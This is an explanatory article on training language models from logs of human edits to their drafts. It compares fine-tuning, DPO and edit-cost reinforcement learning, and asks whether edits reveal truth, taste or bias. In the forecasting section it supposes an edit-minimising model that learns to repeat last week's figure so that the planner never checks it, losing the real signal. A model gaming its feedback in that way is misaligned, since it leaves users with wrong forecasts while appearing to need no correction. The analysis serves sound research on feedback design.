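# Training on logs of human edits to model outputs, and what the edits encode

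## What an edit log records and how models are trained on it

Many people now start from a draft an AI system wrote and correct it before using it. For example, a doctor may fix a visit note, or a planner may raise a sales forecast that looks too low. If the software keeps both versions, it creates an edit log that developers can use to train the next model. These logs are appealing because the corrections come from people who know the work and would have made them anyway. But it is hard to tell what a model learns from them, because a correction may fix a mistake, add a fact the model didn't have, or only reflect the editor's taste.

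Here is one record, invented but ordinary, from an email assistant whose user is called Ana.

| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Request | Ask Jack to speak at our seminar in May. |
| Draft | Hi Jack, could you speak at our seminar in May? Tuesdays suit us best. Best regards, Ana |
| Final version | Hi Jack, could you speak at our seminar in May? Thursdays suit us best. Thanks, Ana |

The new sign-off is taken from an example in *DoubleAgents* (2025), a paper on an assistant that compares its email drafts with the user's edited versions. The system's prompt tells the model to learn from changes in format and style and to ignore changes in content, such as specific dates. The model would therefore learn to use "Thanks" as a sign-off but learn nothing from the edit involving Thursday.

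Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, write x for the input, y for the draft and y′ for the final version. The input is everything the model was given, which may include the open document and the user's calendar as well as the typed request. If the user changes nothing, y′ = y, which they call an empty edit. They describe the editor by an unknown probability distribution, q(y′ | x, y). This distribution depends on y because Ana reached her final version by editing this particular draft, and she would probably have written something else from a blank page.

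### Where the logs come from

Forecasting software can store the statistical forecast next to the planner's final figure. Translators produce the same kind of pair when they post-edit, or correct a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that the usual practice is to publish the corrected text and discard the machine's version.

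Newer products keep both the model's draft and the edited version. Medical scribe programs turn a recorded conversation between doctor and patient into a draft note, and they collect edits during routine paperwork. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied 30,000 visits from one such product, across more than 50 specialties. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Airbnb's software logs every change a customer support agent makes to a machine-written case note.

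Coding assistants work on a larger scale. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24 the company would train on data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. The listed data include outputs "accepted or modified by you". GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees, and reported that users then accepted more of the suggestions in several languages. That is encouraging, though programmers may accept code that isn't good.

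Firms want these logs mainly because the alternative is to pay annotators to compare pairs of outputs and then check the annotators' work. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, call such comparisons expensive, whereas edits arise whenever someone uses the product. Misra and colleagues add that users have a stake in the result, so their edits should be of reasonable quality. Checking the edits can reduce the saving. Airbnb, which did not trust its raw log, had a language model and human reviewers compare the two versions of each note, and trained only on pairs with a clear improvement.

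### What the log leaves out

The most important thing missing from the log is the reason for the edit. Ana may have chosen Thursday because the model misread her calendar, because the seminar had since moved, or because she preferred that day, and the resulting text would be the same. In *Making Revisions Understandable*, Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) separate what changed in a revision from why it changed, and point to the comments in some revision histories as explicit evidence of the reason. Users of an email assistant have no reason to write such comments. Jeong and colleagues therefore had a language model, GPT-4o, guess the intent behind each change in their clinical notes. Because one pass over a note may mix several intents, they first had to split every corrected note into "atomic edits", each the smallest change that a single intent could explain.

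The log also doesn't record how long an edit took. Researchers often use the amount of changed text as a proxy for effort, as Gao and colleagues do, but the two can differ greatly. Replacing one day with another takes a second, or fifteen minutes if Ana first had to find out when the room was free.

An ordinary pair of texts also doesn't show whether the person read the whole draft. The problem is worst for drafts that come back unchanged. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited. The study was small and involved no real patients, so the share may differ in a clinic. But in an edit log,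 those replies would look the same as ones a doctor had read carefully and approved.

Finally, the log usually ends when the person saves or sends, so it doesn't record what happened afterward, such as whether Jack came to the seminar. Airbnb measured handling time and customer satisfaction, but it compared pilot sites with other sites, so the results don't show how well any single note worked. Sales forecasts are an exception, because the actual sales figures arrive later and anyone can compare them with both the model's forecast and the person's edited one.

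### Measuring the size of an edit

Edit distance is the number or size of the changes needed to turn the draft into the final version. For text, the standard choice is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed. Counted in words and ignoring punctuation, Ana's record has a distance of 3, with two substitutions ("Tuesdays" to "Thursdays" and "Best" to "Thanks") and one deletion ("regards"). The sign-off therefore counts for twice as much as the day, although only an error in the day could lead Jack to go to an empty room. The gap is wider when counted in characters, with ten edits for the sign-off and two for the day.

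Longer texts tend to collect more edits, so researchers usually divide by length. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, defined the version that became common in machine translation:

$$\text{TER} = \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{average number of words in the reference translations}}$$

They also allowed a fourth operation, the shift, which moves a run of words to another place and counts as one edit. In their example, the machine wrote "This week the Saudis denied" where the reference had "Saudi Arabia denied this week", and it later left out "American". Correcting the translation takes one shift, two substitutions and one insertion, for a total of 4 edits. The reference has 13 words, so the edit rate is 31%, even though the translation is fluent and almost entirely right.

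Much of that penalty comes from comparing the output with an independently written translation. Snover and colleagues therefore had annotators correct the machine's own output with as few changes as they could, and used the corrected text as the reference. The resulting measure, the human-targeted rate (HTER), is the closest to what an edit log contains. Across two systems, the average rate fell from 49.6% against four independent references to an HTER of 33.5%. A second group of annotators then reviewed the corrected sentences without seeing the machine's output and changed an average of 0.63 more words in each, mostly to fix small errors the first group had left in.

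With an edit log, the final version normally serves as the only reference. Ana's rate is then 3 edits over 16 words, or 19%. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the draft said that a guest "expressed his desire to request a refund". The agent changed this to "wanted to refund" and deleted the word "mentioned" later in the sentence. That is 6 edits against a final version of 11 words, a much higher rate of 55%. (Dividing by the 16 words of the draft, as some researchers do, gives 38%.) The edit left the facts unchanged and, if anything, made the grammar slightly worse. A high rate shows that somebody changed a lot, but it is risky to infer more from it.

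### Three ways to train on the log

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which treats the final version as the right answer. With π(y′ | x) for the probability that the model gives to the text y′ when it receives the input x, training over n records minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

Training makes the model more likely to write the editor's final version. The formula doesn't include the draft, so it doesn't distinguish the words the editor changed from the ones the editor kept. Fourteen of the sixteen words in Ana's final version were the model's own, and each is as much a training target as "Thursdays". An unedited draft also counts as a full example, so the model becomes more likely to write it again. Over a whole log, the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of drafts people leave unedited, whether the drafts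 were right or the people were in a hurry.

Preference optimization uses both texts. It assumes that the editor preferred y′ to y and trains the model to agree. The best-known form is direct preference optimization, or DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For one record its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

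Here π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to departures from the reference model. Each fraction is a text's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. At the start both fractions are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of Ana's final version and halves that of the draft, the loss falls to about 0.626 with β at 0.1. The two emails are identical up to "Tuesdays", and their shared opening cancels out of the formula, so the loss depends only on the text from the first difference onward.

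If the editor changed nothing, the loss stays at log 2 whatever the model does. The push to make the edited text more likely cancels the push to make the original less likely, so training on the record does not change the model.

Berger and colleagues stress another limit of DPO, which is that a model can learn to rank two texts correctly while both remain improbable. Their experiments with a close relative of DPO show how much this can matter. They started from a model that often translated its own instructions into Russian and ignored the source text. On an automatic quality score out of 100, preference training alone brought it to 72.9, supervised fine-tuning on the post-edits to 93.6, and fine-tuning followed by preference training to 94.4. The order of the steps made far less difference for German, which the starting model already handled well.

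Airbnb also followed ordinary fine-tuning with one round of preference training on 8,000 examples built from agents' edits. This extra round raised the completeness of its summaries from 0.824 to 0.842 and the overall score from 0.879 to 0.885. The gain is statistically significant but small. It may partly reflect what language-model judges tend to score highly, since one model helped pick the training pairs and another graded the results.

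The third method is reinforcement learning with edit distance as a cost. The model writes drafts of its own, and training lowers the amount of editing they can be expected to need:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(x, y)\big] + \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here c(x, y) is the average edit distance between the draft y and the versions editors would produce from it, and E is the average over inputs and the drafts the model writes for them. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The method uses only the number 3 from Ana's record and discards which three words she changed. An unedited draft has an edit distance of 0, which is the best possible score.

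A log records the amount of editing only for drafts that users saw, so training on a new draft requires another source for that number. Misra and colleagues propose a second model to predict it from past records, though they analyse this approach only in theory and leave it out of their experiments because it was hard to implement. A firm with enough live users can show them the new drafts and wait for their edits, roughly as some makers of coding agents do with users' reactions. A simpler substitute is to keep the logged final version as a fixed target and reward closeness to it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives a reward of this kind for tasks with a known target text, max(0, 1 − D/n), where D is the Levenshtein distance to the target and n is the length of the longer text. If both are counted in words, Ana's original draft would score 1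 − 3/17, or about 0.82. But a new draft that worded the same message differently would score poorly, even if Ana would have sent it unchanged.

Misra and colleagues also work out when each method needs the least data, assuming that editors tend to move drafts toward a best answer. A more basic difference is how the methods treat unedited drafts, which can make up a large part of the log. In the translation data that Berger and colleagues used, editors left 448 of 7,000 German sentences unchanged, about 6%, but 5,263 of 9,290 Russian ones, or 57%. DPO would learn nothing from the unchanged Russian sentences. Supervised fine-tuning would take more than half of its Russian targets straight from the old translation system, and a cost-based method would score all 5,263 as perfect. If some of the editors were as inattentive as the physicians in the simulation, the last two methods would reinforce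 errors that the editors had missed.

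## Three things a model can learn from the same edits

Whether it is a mistake to reward unedited drafts depends on what the firm wants from the new model. It may want correct facts, output its staff could have written, or just less editing. These aims often call for the same output, so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose a shop sells an average of 100 units of a product in ordinary weeks and 120 in promotion weeks. The forecasting model predicts 100 every week, although its input includes the promotion calendar. The planner raises the forecast to 110 in ordinary weeks and 130 in promotion weeks. These edits correctly add 20 units for promotions, but they also add 10 units every week that don't sell. The log contains the promotion calendar, the model's forecasts and the planner's final figures, but not the sales.

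### Three targets

For a truth-tracking model the target is the outcome itself or, where there is no outcome to measure, the standard that the work should meet. With z for that outcome, the ideal forecast is

$$y_{\text{truth}}(x) = \arg\min_{y}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(y - z)^2 \mid x\big]$$

This is the average of z given the input, which is 100 in ordinary weeks and 120 in promotion weeks. The same idea applies to text, though text needs a measure of error other than squared difference. Sometimes the editor's taste is the standard. If Ana likes to end her emails with "Thanks", her preference alone determines the right sign-off, so a model that copies her is correct.

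For an editor-imitating model the target is q(y′ | x, y), the distribution of final versions given the input and the draft. But the new model has to write before there is any draft to look at. The best it can do is match the editor's behavior averaged over the old model's drafts:

$$\pi_{\text{editor}}(y' \mid x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y)$$

With enough records and a flexible enough model, supervised fine-tuning reproduces this distribution exactly. In the shop example, it gives 110 and 130. Suppose that in one promotion week out of four, the planner hears that a delivery will be late and writes 90 instead of 130. The imitating model would also output 90 in a quarter of promotion weeks. Those weeks would be random, because the model's input doesn't mention deliveries.

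For an edit-avoiding model the target is the output with the lowest average edit distance, c(x, y):

$$y_{\text{avoid}}(x) = \arg\min_{y}\ c(x, y)$$

If deliveries are occasionally late, this model would predict 130 in every promotion week. The planner would change its forecasts by 10 units on average, compared with 15 for the imitating model, which often predicts 90 in the wrong week.

Misra and colleagues define their optimal model in nearly this way, as the one whose outputs are edited least, but add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Accuracy isn't part of the definition. The solution multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by e^(−c/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose β is 10. In an ordinary week, the planner would change a correct forecast of 100 by 10, so that forecast gets a factor of about 0.37. An incorrect forecast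 of 110 gets a factor of 1 because the planner would leave it unchanged.

The table leaves out the late deliveries and adds up one ordinary week and one promotion week. It measures error against average sales, and it assumes that the planner wants 110 and 130 regardless of the draft.

| Model | Ordinary week | Promotion week | Total error | Total editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
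| Truth-tracking | 100 | 120 | 0 | 20 |
| Editor-imitating | 110 | 130 | 20 | 0 |
| Repeats last week's 110 | 110 | 110 | 20 | 0, if the planner never opens repeats |

Replacing the old model with the accurate one halves the editing and removes all the error, so a firm that tracks only edits would see real progress at first. But removing the remaining 20 units of editing brings back 20 units of error.

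The last row assumes that the planner opens a forecast only if it differs from the previous week's final figure. A model that repeats 110 every week would then never be edited, even though it has lost the effect of promotions, the only useful information in the log. The log has no example of a forecast left unopened, because the old model's 100 never matched the previous week's 110 or 130. A model could learn to repeat the figure only by trying it on live users, or by training against a cost predictor that happened to predict a low cost for repeated figures.

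In the simple version of the shop, imitating the planner and avoiding edits lead to the same forecasts, but they lead to different ones once the planner reacts to the draft, as real editors do.

### What moves an editor

At least six things can lie behind an edit, or behind the lack of one:

- A spotted error. The calendar shows a promotion, the draft ignores it, and the planner adds 20.
- Private information. A large customer has phoned to order 10 extra units.
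- Taste. The planner likes round numbers and turns 97 into 100.
- Incentives. The boss complains about empty shelves but never about leftover stock, so the planner adds 10 to be safe.
- Anchoring. The planner would have written 120 unaided, sees a draft of 100, and settles on 110.
- A threshold of effort. The planner thinks 103 would be better than 100 but can't be bothered to change it.

A single edit can mix several of these. The change from 100 to 130 may be 20 for the promotion and 10 for the boss. Only the 20 both improves the forecast and can be inferred from the model's input. An edit based on the customer's phone call also improves the forecast, but it is ungrounded, so a model that copies it learns to add 10 with no basis in its input.

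Anchoring occurs when seeing a draft keeps an editor's final version closer to it than unaided work would be. The classic demonstrations use plainly irrelevant numbers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment by Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. But a model's forecast usually carries some information. A planner who knows the model is good has reason to move toward its forecast, so not all of the effect is a mistake.

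A simple way to write it is

$$y' = y + w\,(e - y)$$

where e is the figure the planner would have written unaided and w, between 0 and 1, is how far the planner moves toward it. With w at 1 there is no anchoring, and the planner in the shop really wants 110 and 130. With w at one half, the same log implies unaided figures of 120 and 160.

A model that learned to write 110 and 130 would still need editing, since the planner would move those drafts halfway again, to 115 and 145. If the firm retrained on each new round of edits, the forecasts would gradually approach 120 and 160. An edit-avoiding model would forecast 120 and 160 from the start, and the planner would leave those forecasts unchanged even though they would be off by 60 units in total.

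An effort threshold has the opposite effect, because it leaves many outputs tied. If the planner ignores gaps of 5 units or less, and there is no anchoring, the planner leaves any draft from 105 to 115 unchanged in an ordinary week. Training on edit cost therefore does not favor 105, the least wrong of them.

### Why the log cannot settle it

Someone who has only the shop's log can tell two stories about it. In one, the planner is right, and the shop sells 110 and 130. In the other, the planner is 10 too high, and the shop sells 100 and 120. Both predict every record equally well. Leaving anchoring aside, with s for average sales and b for the planner's lean in each kind of week,

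$$110 = s_{\text{ordinary}} + b_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad 130 = s_{\text{promotion}} + b_{\text{promotion}}$$

Those are two equations with four unknowns. More weeks of data would make the estimates of 110 and 130 more precise but wouldn't add another equation.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. A biased person misreads results at fixed rates, for example by taking one failure in five for a success. An option that works half the time then seems to work 60% of the time, because 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. This person's choices follow the same pattern as those of someone who reads results correctly and whose option works 60% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two people made them, however long the record.

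Armstrong and Mindermann's result is more general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores actions by how well they serve the person's goals, and a decision procedure p, which turns goals into behavior and includes all the person's errors and biases. The observer knows the behavior π perfectly and looks for pairs of p and R with p(R) = π. They prove that for any behavior and any goals, some decision procedure produces that behavior from those goals, since p can ignore the goals and always produce π. A planner who wants to ruin the shop could therefore also write 110 and 130, if the planner's errors happened to lead to those numbers.

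The usual defense against such stories is to prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find three absurd pairs that are about as short as any:

- The planner has no goals and mechanically writes 110 and 130.
- The planner's only goal is to write 110 and 130.
- The planner's only goal is to avoid writing them, and the planner always does the worst thing for that goal.

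Any sensible pair of goals and a way of pursuing them has a counterpart, with a description of about the same length, in which the goals are reversed and the person pursues them as badly as possible. So preferring shorter descriptions doesn't distinguish someone who wants accurate forecasts from someone who wants inaccurate ones.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones. The paper calls this a conjecture and supports it with informal arguments, such as how much detail a full account of human bias would need and how long people have searched for one without success. But a sensible account could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate what a person does. The mirror-image explanation doesn't depend on the conjecture, but the very modest assumption that people aren't trying to fail rules it out.

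The less dramatic first theorem remains. "The planner is right" and "the planner is 10 too high" are both short and sensible, and assuming that people mostly do well doesn't determine which is correct. The result also doesn't affect imitation. A firm that is content with 110 and 130 can copy the planner without knowing why the planner chose those figures. It needs to separate goals from errors only if it wants a model that does better than the planner.

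Preference optimization doesn't solve this problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO identifies differences in reward only from pairs that people compared. The shop's log pairs 100 with 110 in ordinary weeks and 100 with 130 in promotion weeks. It has no comparison of 120 with 130, which would help.

### What breaks the tie

The most direct remedy is to add the missing outcome, actual sales. If the planner's lean is the same in promotion weeks and ordinary weeks, the equations already fix the effect of promotions at 20 units, and average sales in ordinary weeks are enough to work out the remaining unknowns. If the lean can differ, for instance because the planner gets carried away by promotions, the firm needs sales from both kinds of week. How far real planners lean has to be measured from sales data. Sales must also be a fair measure of demand.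 A shop that stocks only what it forecasts can't sell more than that, so a forecast that is too low may look correct.

The planner's numbers are 10 too high compared with sales, which could be a mistake or a deliberate cushion against empty shelves. The firm doesn't need to know which it is in order to train a model to predict sales, because it can train on the sales directly. But the distinction matters to anyone who wants to use the planner's judgment where there are no sales to check.

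Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022) examines when mistakes can be distinguished from goals and private information, using New York City judges' pretrial release decisions. The data include whether released defendants returned to court, but not whether detained defendants would have. Rambachan shows that no pattern of decisions proves a mistake if a judge's goals may depend on everything about a defendant, or if the missing outcomes could be anything.

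Two additions change that. First, some characteristics, such as past failures to appear, must affect the judge's prediction but not the judge's goals. Second, there must be limits on what the missing outcomes could have been, which Rambachan gets from the nearly random assignment of judges to cases. Then, if defendants are alike in everything that may affect the goals, a judge who releases one group and detains another that is certain to be less risky is making a mistake. At least 20% of the judges made mistakes of this kind, provided the assumption about goals is right. In the shop, the matching assumption would be that the planner wants the same cushion with or without a promotion. A lean of 10 in both kinds of week could then be deliberate, but 10 in one and 30 in the other would point to an error.

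Another approach is to learn a person's errors from choices where the goal is obvious, then use them to interpret choices where it isn't. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, imagine someone who has just seen three heads in a row. Given a choice between a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails and one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, this person takes the second. People want more money, so the choice reveals a belief that tails is due. Without the streak, the same person prefers bets that pay five pieces of fruit to bets that pay four. After three heads, the person gives up a bet that pays five apples on tails for one that pays four oranges on tails. An observer who knows about the mistaken belief can conclude that the person prefers oranges.

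The step from coins to fruit assumes that the error stays the same, which is harder to accept for real work. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on simulated people with various biases who moved around a grid collecting rewards. A neural network learned how they made decisions from 7,000 tasks with known goals, then inferred the goals in 1,000 others. Acting on those inferred goals earned 89.5% of the possible reward. With the same network, assuming perfect rationality earned 67.0%, and assuming noisy rationality, where better actions are more likely but not certain, earned 79.7%.

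Shah and colleagues also ran a version without any known goals. If training started from a network that had learned to imitate a perfectly rational person, the result was still 86.4%, but without that start it fell to 2.6%. So assuming that people are close to rational can replace a great deal of data. They call it a very strong assumption that a person has the same bias across many tasks. In an edit log, the equivalent of a task with a known goal is a record whose right answer somebody has checked. In the experiments that used known goals, seven tasks in eight had one, and few firms could check that large a share of their records.

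Most work on learning from human feedback skips these steps and assumes noisy rationality. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects to the common practice of using one fixed noise level for all feedback, and gives less weight to choices where a bias is likely. That helps only if someone knows where the biases are. A constant bias in the planner's figures, unlike random errors, wouldn't average out over many weeks, so after 1,000 weeks the method would estimate 110 with very high confidence.

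Researchers disagree about how much harm a wrong assumption of this kind does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that a very mild error in the model of the person can cause a very large error in the inferred goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a similar worst case, but they construct it by placing the person's quirks on exactly the actions in the dataset. They also show that the expected squared error in the goals grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person when the person's choices respond smoothly to their goals. The shop looks like the milder case, since overlooking a lean of 10 makes the estimate of sales only 10 too high.

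A firm can also ask planners about their edits. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people first said which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then chose among lotteries, and could reconsider wherever the two conflicted. Many changed their choices to fit the rules, which is good evidence that the original choices were mistakes. A planner who adds 10 to please the boss could probably say so if asked, while one who expects to sell 110 would confirm the figure.

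Changing what people see can reveal some biases but not others. Biechy and colleagues consider users who discount bad news about an option they already believe in. If an observer makes that option fail many times in a row, a user without this bias drops it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. The test may not reveal a bias that doesn't depend on belief. For instance, if both users recognize every failure, they react to the forced failures in the same way.

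Varying the drafts in the shop would also have mixed results. Suppose the planner changes a draft of 100 to 110 in one ordinary week and leaves a draft of 120 unchanged in another. The final figure moved half as much as the draft, so w is one half and the unaided estimate is 120. The firm has measured the anchoring, but it still doesn't know that the shop sells 100.

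## Training methods that assume edits are improvements

Researchers who study learning from edits usually get around this gap by assuming that edits improve the output, at least on average. They can then prove how quickly a model improves and which training method suits which kind of editor. How useful these proofs are in a real workplace depends on what they count as an improvement.

### Corrections that only have to help a little

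Coactive learning makes the mildest form of the assumption. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) proposed it for web search, recommendations and machine translation. In each round, the system receives an input x and presents an output y, and the user returns a somewhat better output, y′, which doesn't have to be the best possible one, y\*. Someone who fixes two bad sentences on a translated web page and ignores the rest has still given useful feedback.

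Let U(x, y) be the usefulness of an output to the user, which the system never observes. The feedback is α-informative if

$$U(x, y') - U(x, y) \ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(U(x, y^*) - U(x, y)\big) - \xi$$

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the correction achieves. The slack, ξ, is 0 if the correction achieves that share and positive if it falls short, for instance because the user made the output worse.

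Their basic algorithm describes each output by a list of features and assumes that usefulness is a weighted sum of them, with unknown true weights w\*. It presents the output that scores highest under its current weights. After the correction, it adds the features of the corrected version to the weights and subtracts those of the draft. The average regret over T rounds is the average gap in usefulness between the best output and the one the system presented. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that

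$$\text{average regret} \ \le\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(S + \frac{2R\,\lVert w^*\rVert}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

where S is the average slack per round and R is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors. The second term shrinks as rounds accumulate, though halving it takes four times as many, and they prove that no algorithm can beat that rate in general. The idea behind the proof is that improvements run out. All T corrections together can't add more than 2R‖w\*‖√T of usefulness. If each correction closes a fixed share of the gap, the gaps must therefore get smaller too.

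The first term doesn't shrink if the user keeps making the same mistake. In the shop, suppose usefulness, U, is the negative of the forecast error. Once the system has learned to predict 110 in ordinary weeks, the planner leaves the forecast alone, though 100 would be better by 10 units. The correction should have gained 10α but gained nothing, so the slack is 10α every week. Dividing by α gives 10, so the bound permits an average error of 10 units forever, which is exactly the error the shop gets. If U instead measures how much the planner likes the forecast, there is no slack and the same forecasts are perfect.

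Shivaswamy and Joachims did test their assumption, using records of 16 students who had answered ten questions with Google. They built a corrected ranking by moving every result a student clicked to the top. Five assessors separately judged how relevant the results were, and by their judgments the corrected ranking was better on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. The pattern held even for students who had received Google's top ten in reverse order. This is good evidence for clicks, but rewriting a sentence, unlike moving a page up a list, can introduce a false statement.

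### Preferences written out in words

Gao and colleagues make a stronger assumption, which is that a hidden preference drives every edit and that a system which knew it would need the least editing. Their method, CIPHER, leaves the language model's weights alone and collects written descriptions of what the user likes:

1. When a new document arrives, the program finds the most similar past documents (one or five of them, depending on the version).
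2. If it finds several, the language model merges the descriptions stored with them into one, such as "concise, with bullet points".
3. The model writes a draft with that description in its prompt.
4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edit is very small, the program stores the description it used. Otherwise the model writes a new description that would explain the edit, and the program stores that instead.

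With GPT-4 as the model, the best versions lowered the total edit distance over 200 documents from 48,269 to 32,974 tokens (words or pieces of words) for summaries, and from 31,103 to 8,391 for emails. Drafts written with the true preferences in the prompt needed 6,573 tokens of editing for summaries and 1,851 for emails. When the program used a single description inferred from the early rounds for everything afterward, rather than matching the description to the document, summaries needed 65,218 tokens of editing, more than with no learning.

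The editor in these tests was also GPT-4, and its prompt specified what to prefer, such as news summaries that suit young children or movie-review summaries in question-and-answer form. It first checked whether a draft met the preference and rewrote it only if it didn't. Gao and colleagues added this check because GPT-4, when simply told to edit, changed even drafts that already complied. The editor had no reason to change a draft except to meet the preference, so the assumption that edits are improvements was true by design. In a small follow-up, three people edited 20 outputs, but the researchers told them what to prefer too.

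Even with such orderly editors, less editing didn't reliably mean a more accurate description of the preference. Gao and colleagues checked how often an inferred description was closer to the true preference than to the preferences for other kinds of document. The version that needed the least editing on emails passed this test 36% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The three other versions needed more editing but passed 44 to 49% of the time. The results varied a lot between runs, so the difference may be noise. A clear advantage of written descriptions is that the user can read and correct them. For example, a planner would almost certainly notice a line that said "adds 10 every week".

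### The balance equation

Misra and colleagues analyze training that changes the model itself, and their central assumption concerns the editor's distribution, q. They call it the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi_*(y' \mid x)}{\pi_*(y \mid x)}$$

Here π\* is the optimal model, the one with the lowest penalized edit cost. Suppose π\* gives Ana's email a probability of 0.6 when it ends with "Thanks" and 0.2 when it ends with "Best regards". Then Ana must be three times as likely to change "Best regards" to "Thanks" as to do the reverse.

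If the equation holds, then for any two texts that the log pairs as draft and final version, the probability that a given one is the final version depends only on the difference between their edit costs. DPO assumes comparisons of this form, so the result justifies using DPO on an edit log, even though an editor wrote one text in each pair by revising the other.

The equation doesn't fit the most consistent editors. If Ana always replaces "Best regards" and never puts it back, the left side involves a division by zero, while the right side is finite for any two texts that the old model might have written. The equation holds only if editors occasionally make a good draft worse, and do so at the right rate.

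Misra and colleagues also assume that, whatever the draft, the editor has at least some probability γ of going straight to the best output. From the two assumptions they derive a contraction:

$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi_* \rVert \ \le\ (1 - \gamma)\,\lVert \pi - \pi_* \rVert$$

Here q∘π is the distribution of texts produced when the editor works on drafts from the model π. The bars denote total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If γ is 0.3, one pass of editing removes at least 30% of the distance to the optimal model, and five passes leave at most 17% of it. A firm that repeatedly trains on edits, shows people the new drafts and collects their edits would therefore approach π\*. At π\*, editing no longer changes the overall mix of texts, although editors may still change individual drafts.

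### When each training method should win

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to write what editors produce in one pass, so the model also learns any problems they didn't fix. The method's error bound includes a term that more data can't remove, which grows with 1 − γ and with the distance between the old model and the optimal one. Supervised fine-tuning is a good choice when editors fix all the problems or the old model was already close to optimal.

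DPO has no such leftover error, because an edit only has to show which of two texts is better. How much data it needs depends on how well the logged pairs cover the differences that matter. If neither the old model nor any editor ever used bullet points, the new model can't learn anything about them from the log.

The bound for reinforcement learning on edit cost doesn't use the balance equation. Under this bound, the method needs less data when the cost follows a simple rule and when the old model already writes some drafts like the optimal model's. This would be the case, for example, if editors cared mainly about length and the old drafts varied in length.

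These results show how much data is enough for each method, but a method may need much less. They suggest which method to try first but don't prove that it will perform best.

Misra and colleagues tested fine-tuning and DPO on Gao and colleagues' two tasks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the drafts, and a larger model, Qwen 3 32B, edited them. Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 records for summaries and 10,000 for emails with strong editors, then the same numbers with weak editors. A strong editor applied every preference for the document, while a weak editor applied a random selection of them each time, which corresponds to a lower γ. In both cases, the final test used a strong editor and 200 new documents. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better.

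| Method | Summaries, strong editors | Summaries, weak editors | Emails, strong editors | Emails, weak editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for fine-tuning fit the theory well. On summaries, fine-tuning on strong editors' work removed over two fifths of the editing, while fine-tuning on weak editors' work removed almost none. The case for DPO is less clear. With weak editors, it beat fine-tuning on summaries by 0.83 to 0.93 (lower is better), but the fine-tuning result had a spread of 0.19 across three runs. When a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, did the editing in the final test, the two methods scored about the same, at 0.78 and 0.77.

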